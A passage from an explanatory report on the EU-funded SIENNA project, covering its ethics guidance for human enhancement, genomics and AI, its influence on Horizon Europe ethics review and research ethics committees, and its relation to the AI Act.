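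These would be useful because the 2021 guidance leaves gaps. It classes technologies that need updates as higher-risk and tells developers to consider who owns the software in an implant, but it does not say who should maintain the implant if the manufacturer goes out of business. For drugs, it mentions addiction only as one of several side effects to assess.

### An expert body, funding rules and medicine

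SIENNA's *Methods for promoting ethics for human enhancement* (2021) combines the guidelines with proposals for institutions. The most ambitious proposal was an international expert body that would track developments in enhancement, assess their moral and social consequences, and advise on regulation. According to the policy brief, no policy-oriented body at the European level was tracking these developments. The new body would partly make up for the lack of a professional organisation, but the brief does not propose a budget or legal basis for it.

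SIENNA also called for a review of how European research funders and ethics committees decide on projects that could lead to enhancement. Both would need to know enough about the technologies to recognise such projects, since applicants may not mention the possibility.

SIENNA's remaining proposal was that medical organisations and policymakers should settle whether enhancement is, or should be, part of medicine and which rules apply to it. This would help with clinical trials. If enhancement is not medicine, researchers do not know which procedure to follow when they test it on healthy people. If it is medicine, doctors have to reconcile it with their professional duty to expose patients to risk only for the sake of treatment.

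The researchers discussed the guidelines at a workshop in October 2020 and sent a second draft to stakeholders in November. From 11 to 25 January 2021, the public could comment on the guidelines and on the plan for an expert body.

### Sequencing and gene editing

Genomics already had many ethics codes and professional organisations. SIENNA's *Ethical Analysis of Human Genetics and Genomics* (2019) covered current issues and those likely to emerge fairly soon. Hansson's *Proposal for an ethical framework for the assessment of genomics technologies* (2020) then based its framework mainly on established principles.

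Hansson, a bioethicist at Uppsala University, had little faith in looking further ahead, although SIENNA relied on anticipatory ethics. The framework describes foresight as having limited value because there is no factual evidence about the future. It also reports that experts at SIENNA's own foresight workshops complained that the discussions concentrated on disadvantages and went over issues in prenatal testing that people had discussed since the 1980s. Hansson preferred to ask researchers, who know the science, where their own projects might lead.

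Sequencing a whole genome can reveal risks that nobody was looking for and doctors can do nothing about. Patients may feel guilty about passing on a condition or worry about an illness they never develop, and some may prefer not to know. But sequencing can also save a life. In Sweden, it showed that a boy with cancer had a mutation targeted by a drug in trials on adults. He received the drug and recovered. A cancer charity and a national genomics programme then decided to offer sequencing to all children with cancer. Hansson concludes that the value of a test depends on its context, and that health services must make sure patients benefit from the results.

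Gene editing could disable genes that cause disease, but scientists may use it before they know enough about the risks. Hansson gives the example of the Chinese scientist who edited the embryos of two girls to try to make them immune to HIV and was sentenced to three years in prison. Hansson calls the experiment clearly premature because no evidence supported it and nobody had properly compared its benefits and risks.

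That objection concerns timing and evidence, so it would no longer apply if heritable editing became safe and effective. The framework takes no explicit position on whether anyone should then use it. The documents on enhancement are stricter. Erden and Brey treat inherited genetic enhancement as illegal, and Kühler and colleagues point out that future generations cannot consent to it. SIENNA therefore opposed heritable editing for enhancement but left its use against disease unresolved, although the Oviedo Convention rules out both.

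### Self-assessment for genetic research

The framework includes guidelines for ethics self-assessment, mainly for researchers in genetics and genomics. Funders would ask for the assessment at the start of a project and again later. Hansson argues that ethics committees usually review a project only once, so a researcher who runs into something unexpected often has nobody to go back to.

Researchers first identify the people directly concerned, what each has at stake and where their interests conflict. They then answer questions under nine principles. Four come from the standard textbook of biomedical ethics by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress:

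- Autonomy: do participants understand the research, and can they withdraw?
- Non-maleficence: could the project answer its question with less harm?
- Beneficence: are the people who benefit the same as those who bear the risks?
- Justice: could less vulnerable people take part instead?

Hansson adapted the other five principles from an American epidemiology association. They cover privacy, giving results back to participants, openness to other researchers, credit for colleagues' work, and intellectual property. Under these principles, researchers are custodians of data and samples rather than owners. For details, the framework refers researchers to 25 existing guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences.

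The questions are short and practical, but the researchers who answer them usually want their project to go ahead. Hansson acknowledges that they may focus too narrowly on its immediate benefits and risks, and suggests ongoing dialogue with stakeholders and other experts. But the framework limits stakeholders to people directly concerned, "for practical reasons", so it could easily leave out someone who might suffer from a later use of the results.

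Hansson wanted outside review for experimental treatments that do not yet have enough evidence for a formal trial. Such treatments are too rare for each hospital or country to set up its own review system, so the European Medicines Agency, the World Health Organization or the OECD could host a "Patient Ombudsman" to advise scientists who plan them.

Patients could also appeal to the ombudsman if an authority refused them genetic testing of embryos before implantation. Hansson describes three such refusals in Sweden. One involved a couple who loved their child with galactosaemia, an inherited metabolic disease, but felt unable to cope with a second affected child. The ombudsman's advice would have no legal force, so the authority could refuse a patient again.

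An expert panel discussed the self-assessment guidelines on 10 and 11 September 2020, four months after Hansson completed the framework. The January consultation followed, with a webinar for patients and the public on the 18th. Rodrigues and colleagues list these events but do not say what changed as a result.

### A code for sharing genomic data

Genomic research often requires data from several countries with different privacy laws. Molnár‐Gábor and Korbel (2020), in *Genomic data sharing in Europe is stumbling*, observed that even EU member states were applying the General Data Protection Regulation differently. They argued that codes of conduct would help, though other measures might also be needed.

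SIENNA proposed an international code for researchers and others responsible for managing data in international genomic research, as Segerdahl (2022) explains on Uppsala University's ethics blog. It sets out ten ethical principles and 23 articles on good practice. The articles cover how to govern, collect, store and share data, and what to do when researchers are compelled to disclose it. They also cover public engagement and data from low- and middle-income countries, whose researchers and participants might otherwise be exploited.

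The September 2020 panel also discussed the code. The project's scientific advisory board gave written feedback, and members of professional organisations commented. Rodrigues and colleagues list the January consultation only under the self-assessment guidelines, so it may not have influenced the code.

When SIENNA made its proposal, the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international network of more than 500 organisations, already had a code on the same subject. Sugano (2014) had set it out six years earlier in *International code of conduct for genomic and health-related data sharing*. SIENNA consulted the alliance, among other organisations, but the alliance had little reason to replace its own code. WHO (2024) later issued international principles for genome data.

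Rodrigues and colleagues had warned that SIENNA's codes could conflict with existing ones and lack "fixed guardians" once the project was over. Their account of the outreach up to June 2021 mentions no organisation that had adopted the data-sharing code. In November 2022, after Amal Matar and nine co-authors had published the code in *Developing World Bioethics*, Segerdahl still described it as a proposal.

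## What did SIENNA change in EU research funding and law?

SIENNA had its clearest effect on research funding, partly because of its timing. Horizon Europe started in 2021, as the project was finishing its guidance, and Karatzas (2022) pointed out in slides for applicants that AI was a new category in the programme's ethics review. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, the European Commission invited SIENNA to write review guidance on AI and human enhancement. No institution made a comparable request for the project's legal work.

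### How Horizon Europe reviews ethics

The regulation that set up Horizon Europe requires participants to provide an ethics self-assessment covering all foreseeable ethics issues. Applicants first answer a table of yes-or-no questions in nine categories, such as human participants, personal data, animals and AI. If they answer yes to any question, they must explain how they will deal with the issue. They do this in two text fields, each limited to 5,000 characters according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026).

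According to *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026), ethics experts then screen the proposals in line for funding. They clear those that raise no ethics issues, flag those with ordinary issues and send serious or complex cases to a full assessment by at least four external experts. The external experts can clear a proposal, attach requirements or ask for more information. They can reject it only after a second assessment, which is reserved for exceptional cases. Once a project is running, the Commission can check whether the researchers are doing what they promised.

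Suppose a consortium wants to build software that recommends which patients a doctor should see first. The consortium has to answer yes to the question on AI, and probably to those on human participants and personal data. It must also explain how it will avoid bias, how doctors will keep meaningful control over the decision and how patients will find out that an AI was involved. The University of Ljubljana lists AI that involves human-machine cooperation among its examples of serious or complex issues, so the proposal could well go to a full assessment. The experts might then require an independent ethics adviser, which would become an obligation in the grant agreement.

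### What SIENNA supplied

SIENNA contributed to the AI section of the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), the main guide for applicants. Rodrigues and colleagues do not specify which passages came from the project. One is probably the list of "inherently problematic" aims, such as deceiving people or creating addiction, because it closely matches the list in Ethics by Design. The guide also requires applicants to demonstrate technical robustness and safety, the heading that SIENNA's own method leaves out.

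The guide contains five questions about AI for Horizon Europe applicants. They cover whether the project involves AI, whether the system could discriminate, whether it influences human decisions, whether it could harm society or the environment, and whether it raises other issues, such as deception or lifelike robots. The form can be much shorter. The Slovak Academy of Sciences' *Ethics Issues table* has a single question on AI and leaves applicants to explain the rest. Applicants who do not read the guide could therefore easily miss most of what SIENNA wanted them to consider.

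The second contribution was the note on Ethics by Design of 25 November 2021. Albena Kuyumdzhieva, a Commission official, coordinated its preparation, and several of her colleagues reviewed it. She also reviewed the third contribution, the Erden and Brey guidance on enhancement. She and Isidoros Karatzas, another official, had commented on a draft of SIENNA's genomics framework as early as April 2020, according to its document history. SIENNA's members therefore already knew the officials responsible for ethics review when those officials needed new guidance, which probably helped more than any of the project's policy briefs.

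SIENNA also trained the people who would use the material. It taught Ethics by Design to Commission staff on 4 March 2021 and to the Commission's external ethics experts the next day, and held sessions on enhancement the same month. Training the external experts may have mattered most, because they decide which proposals need further work.

The guidance on enhancement is much less visible to applicants than the guidance on AI. Enhancement has no category of its own in the table of ethics issues, and the Commission's guide mentions genetic enhancement and "the creation of androids and cyborgs" only as examples under "other ethics issues". A team developing a treatment that could also enhance healthy people would have no reason to look for SIENNA's screening questions unless it already knew about them. SIENNA (2021), the project's policy brief on enhancement, had already warned that ethical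 and legislative review can miss such research because its potential is difficult to predict.

### What is binding and what is advice?

The people who wrote the guidance describe its status rather generously. Brey said in CORDIS's *Placing ethics at the heart of emerging technologies* that the Commission would use the AI and enhancement guidelines in its ethics review, potentially for hundreds of projects. Rodrigues and colleagues called Ethics by Design "the recommended framework" for AI projects. Erden and Brey wrote in *Science* that the Commission had "endorsed" their enhancement guidelines, although the article has a disclaimer that it does not reflect the Commission's views.

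The note by Dainow and Brey has a stronger disclaimer. It "does not constitute official EU guidance", creates no new obligations for researchers and is not mandatory for applicants. Its status as an expert paper may also explain why the reviewers' comments mentioned earlier remained in the published text. Outsiders do not always notice the distinction, and in 2024 AI4People cited the note as an "EU Commission Paper".

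These descriptions are compatible because the Commission can recommend a method without requiring it. Applicants must submit the self-assessment, comply with the law and meet any requirements the experts attach to their grant. The 63 tasks in Ethics by Design are optional, though they would help applicants answer the required questions.

It is less clear whether Ethics by Design is optional for "highly innovative activities". The University of Ljubljana quotes a standard clause, included in every report on a proposal's ethics, under which beneficiaries "must follow the guidance" in the self-assessment guide. For AI in general, that guide presents Ethics by Design as an approach that makes compliance easier, but for highly innovative activities it instructs applicants to use the method. A strict reader could conclude that Ethics by Design is compulsory for those projects. The Commission probably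 did not intend this, given the disclaimer, but it would be easy to clarify.

A successful applicant's own promises can also become binding. Eureka, an international network that supports joint research projects, warns in *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2025) that the self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement and may create contractual obligations. Under such a rule, a team that voluntarily promises to follow Ethics by Design may have to do so.

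### The guidance in 2026

The Commission's guide has changed little since SIENNA ended. In March 2026, five years after the project, Fernandez-Ranada was still using version 2.0, dated 13 July 2021, and the University of Ljubljana cited the same version in April. Fernandez-Ranada also advised applicants to use Ethics by Design to avoid discrimination, for example by testing an algorithm with "counterfactual evaluation", in which developers change a detail such as a person's sex and see whether the result changes.

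The guide is most obviously dated in its treatment of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Version 2.0 describes the Act, which became law in 2024, as a proposal "pending adoption". Fernandez-Ranada's list of key sources does not include the Act. Eureka has kept its own guide more up to date. The change history in its *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026) shows new information about the Act in July 2023 and June 2025.

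Researchers have to obey the Act whether or not the Commission's guide mentions it, because their grant agreements require them to comply with EU law. But the Act's exemptions limit what it adds to the ethics review. They cover AI systems that people develop and use solely for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The consortium with the patient software could do much of its laboratory work outside the Act, but would have to check the rules before trying the software in a hospital. The Act does not replace the ethics review, which starts much earlier, when the project is still a proposal.

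### Ethics committees outside medicine

The Commission's review covers only projects that apply for EU money. Most other research depends on local or national research ethics committees, which have much more legal authority in medicine than in other fields. Under the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, for example, a country must refuse to authorise a trial if an ethics committee has issued a negative opinion that is valid for the whole country, but there is no equivalent rule for an experiment with a chatbot.

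In SIENNA's deliverable D5.1, *Report documenting elements to open and complement operational guidelines for research ethics*, Tambornino, Lanzerath and colleagues (2021) examined whether research ethics committees could use medical guidelines for new technologies. They chose four documents, including the Declaration of Helsinki, and in October 2020 asked committee members and other stakeholders to apply them to three invented projects, one from each of SIENNA's fields.

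The genomics project was the most outrageous. Its researchers wanted to replace genes supposedly responsible for violence with "empathy genes" in prisoners serving long sentences in a developing country. Medical guidelines gave the participants plenty to object to, including weak evidence, doubtful consent and an unfair choice of subjects. They still found no guidelines for genetic changes that would affect future generations. (Tambornino and colleagues noted that nobody asked why all the prisoners seemed to be men.)

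The enhancement project, which involved a removable device that helps people run faster, was harder to judge even though it was much less dangerous. It did not clearly involve a medical device, target vulnerable patients or alter anyone permanently. The participants worried about inequality and unrealistic expectations among athletes, but existing guidelines gave them few grounds to object. They concluded that they could not fully review the enhancement side of the project.

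Tambornino and colleagues concluded that medical guidelines are useful but insufficient. These guidelines mainly protect study participants, while a new technology may harm people outside the study. In a clinical trial, for example, a committee protects autonomy by checking that participants understand the risks and agree to them. In research on a face recognition system, autonomy could mean that of the system's users, of the people it identifies or of a whole community.

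Tambornino and colleagues mainly proposed adding social and environmental well-being to the four standard principles of biomedical ethics. They also wanted each committee to have a permanent core of ethicists, lawyers and researchers who know the technology, and to invite specialists and community representatives for particular projects. These proposals are sensible, but they leave the hardest parts to the committees. Under the fifth principle, committees would have to consider society, but they would still have to work out how to weigh a small risk to millions of people against a benefit to a few. Tambornino and colleagues also left open whether committees need formal guidelines or something more flexible, such as a decision tree.

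The European Network of Research Ethics Committees (EUREC) already supported these proposals, because its own staff had led the report. In its *Position paper on ethics reviews outside biomedical research* (March 2021), EUREC noted that funders and journals ask for ethics review even where no law requires it, and that some researchers have trouble finding a committee to do it. EUREC suggested that medical committees could share their experience. It also planned to develop SIENNA's work further in a working group on non-medical reviews.

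Much of the later work took place in other EU projects. TechEthos' *Criteria for ethical review by RECs in emerging technology research* (2023) dealt with the same problem, and Lanzerath was one of its reviewers. For another TechEthos report, Seedall, Lindemann and colleagues, all from EUREC, surveyed members of research ethics committees and found that the committees still had limited scope and expertise. The committees of EUREC's members evidently still faced the problem that SIENNA had described.

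### The legal analyses

SIENNA published its comparison of laws in three deliverables: D2.2 on genomics, D3.2 on enhancement and D4.2 on AI and robotics. The project published separate reports on Brazil, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom for all three fields, and also covered China for genomics and the United States for AI. A later deliverable, D5.6, recommended changes to the law.

In a 2020 article in the *Journal of Responsible Technology*, Rowena Rodrigues, who led much of the work on AI, discussed the gaps, including opaque algorithms, discrimination, decisions that people cannot contest, and uncertainty about who is liable for damage. Most of these problems existed before AI, but AI makes them harder to solve with existing law. For instance, someone who suspects discrimination may have a legal right to equal treatment but no way to find out how the software reached its decision.

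The project sent its EU-level brief on AI to the Commission, the European Parliament, and the EU's fundamental rights agency and data protection bodies. It emailed a second brief to policymakers in 39 countries. It also took part in seven consultations, which Rodrigues and colleagues regard as a key achievement.

| Date | Organisation | Subject | Result reported by Rodrigues and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
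| May 2020 | European Parliament's legal affairs committee | Ethical framework for AI and robotics | None |
| June 2020 | European Commission | White paper on AI | None |
| July 2020 | UNESCO | Recommendation on AI ethics | Many suggestions appeared in the next draft |
| September 2020 | European Commission | Early plans for a law on AI | None |
| October 2020 | France's digital ethics committee | Chatbots | None |
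| October 2020 | UNICEF | AI and children | Three points appeared in a summary of responses |
| November 2020 | UN Committee on the Rights of the Child | Children's rights online | None |

The evidence is strongest for UNESCO; for UNICEF, it shows only that someone read SIENNA's submission. UNESCO's next draft mentioned human rights more often, made "do no harm" the first principle and added a recommendation on redress, all of which SIENNA had requested. It also no longer treated trustworthiness as a value with its own section. SIENNA had advised against using the term, although it had taken its own AI principles from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Other respondents may have asked for the same changes, so SIENNA cannot claim sole credit.

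There is less evidence of influence on EU law. Rodrigues and colleagues list 22 publications and projects that had cited or used SIENNA's work by mid-2021. Only one, a European Parliament research study of September 2020 that cited D4.2, came from a legislature. By the end of March 2021, D4.2 had 246 downloads and the EU-level brief on AI had 200. Most of the national reports had between 4 and 16, although some had probably been online for only a few weeks.

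### How do SIENNA's ideas compare with the AI Act?

Several parts of the AI Act resemble the project's ideas but are often narrower. Like Ethics by Design, the Act requires developers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from context. SIENNA's method is stricter because it also tests whether users have understood the notice.

In its comments to UNESCO, SIENNA called for impact assessments that look at more than the labour market. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. These include public bodies, as well as companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, but many private employers do not have to assess their hiring software in this way. SIENNA also wanted people to have a means of redress. Under the Act, people can complain to a national authority, and in some cases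 they can demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, such as a refused loan, which may help them challenge it.

The two differ more over institutions. Rodrigues was the lead author of SHERPA's proposal for a European agency for AI, which used SIENNA's legal analysis. The AI Act instead relies on national authorities, an AI Office inside the Commission and a board of member state representatives.

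None of these similarities shows that SIENNA influenced the Act, because many other organisations had made similar demands. Showing influence would require evidence of a specific request followed by a change in the text, as in the UNESCO comparison.

### The sister projects

SIENNA's closest partner was SHERPA, which wrote the first version of Ethics by Design. SHERPA's *Ethics by Design* recommended that the Commission promote the method through training and guidelines for Horizon Europe researchers. This support was useful but hardly independent, because the University of Twente, Trilateral Research and EUREC belonged to both projects and ideas passed easily between the two.

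PANELFIT, which ran from 2018 to 2021, dealt with the ethics and law of research in information technology. Its coordinator met regularly with the coordinators of SIENNA and SHERPA. Iñigo de Miguel Beriain of PANELFIT and Bernd Stahl of SHERPA helped review the Ethics by Design note. On 23 March 2021, the three projects held an online workshop with the European Parliament's panel on science and technology. More than 200 people attended.

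The TechEthos project began as SIENNA was ending and planned to use SIENNA's methods for analysing the ethics and law of emerging technologies. Another project, HYBRIDA, consulted SIENNA's genomics results for its work on organoids, small clusters of cells that imitate organs.

In a Horizon Europe call, CORDIS's *Ensuring reliability and trust in quality of Research Ethics expertise*, the Commission also asked applicants to build on earlier EU projects, including SIENNA, PANELFIT and SHERPA. According to CORDIS's *Integrating ethics into emerging technologies*, the iRECS project did so between October 2022 and September 2025, when it developed training for researchers and ethics experts. SIENNA's work therefore stayed in use, mostly among people who already specialised in research ethics.

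### The project's own list of weaknesses

Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledged that some reports came out late, staff left, and partners sometimes contacted the same stakeholders twice because nobody had organised the communication clearly. The grant agreement had also put less emphasis on influencing policy. The final proposals were late, which left little time to find organisations willing to adopt them.

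A more serious weakness was that the consortium had too few partners from science, engineering and industry. This matters most for Ethics by Design, which asks engineers to change how they work. SIENNA consulted engineers and companies, but the people it consulted did not have to use the result. A software company in the consortium could have tried the 63 tasks on a real product and reported how long they took. The researchers also admitted making little effort to work with the main private providers of training and certification, even though certificates were central to their strategy for industry.

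The SIENNA consortium listed the lack of "fixed guardians" for the codes and strategies as an outside threat rather than a weakness of the project. This is a little generous, since the consortium knew from the beginning that its funding would end in 2021 and could have looked for owners earlier. The Commission did take on the guidance for Horizon Europe, because it runs the ethics review and needs something to give applicants. But someone still has to keep that guidance current, since the Ethics by Design note dates from a year before the release of ChatGPT.
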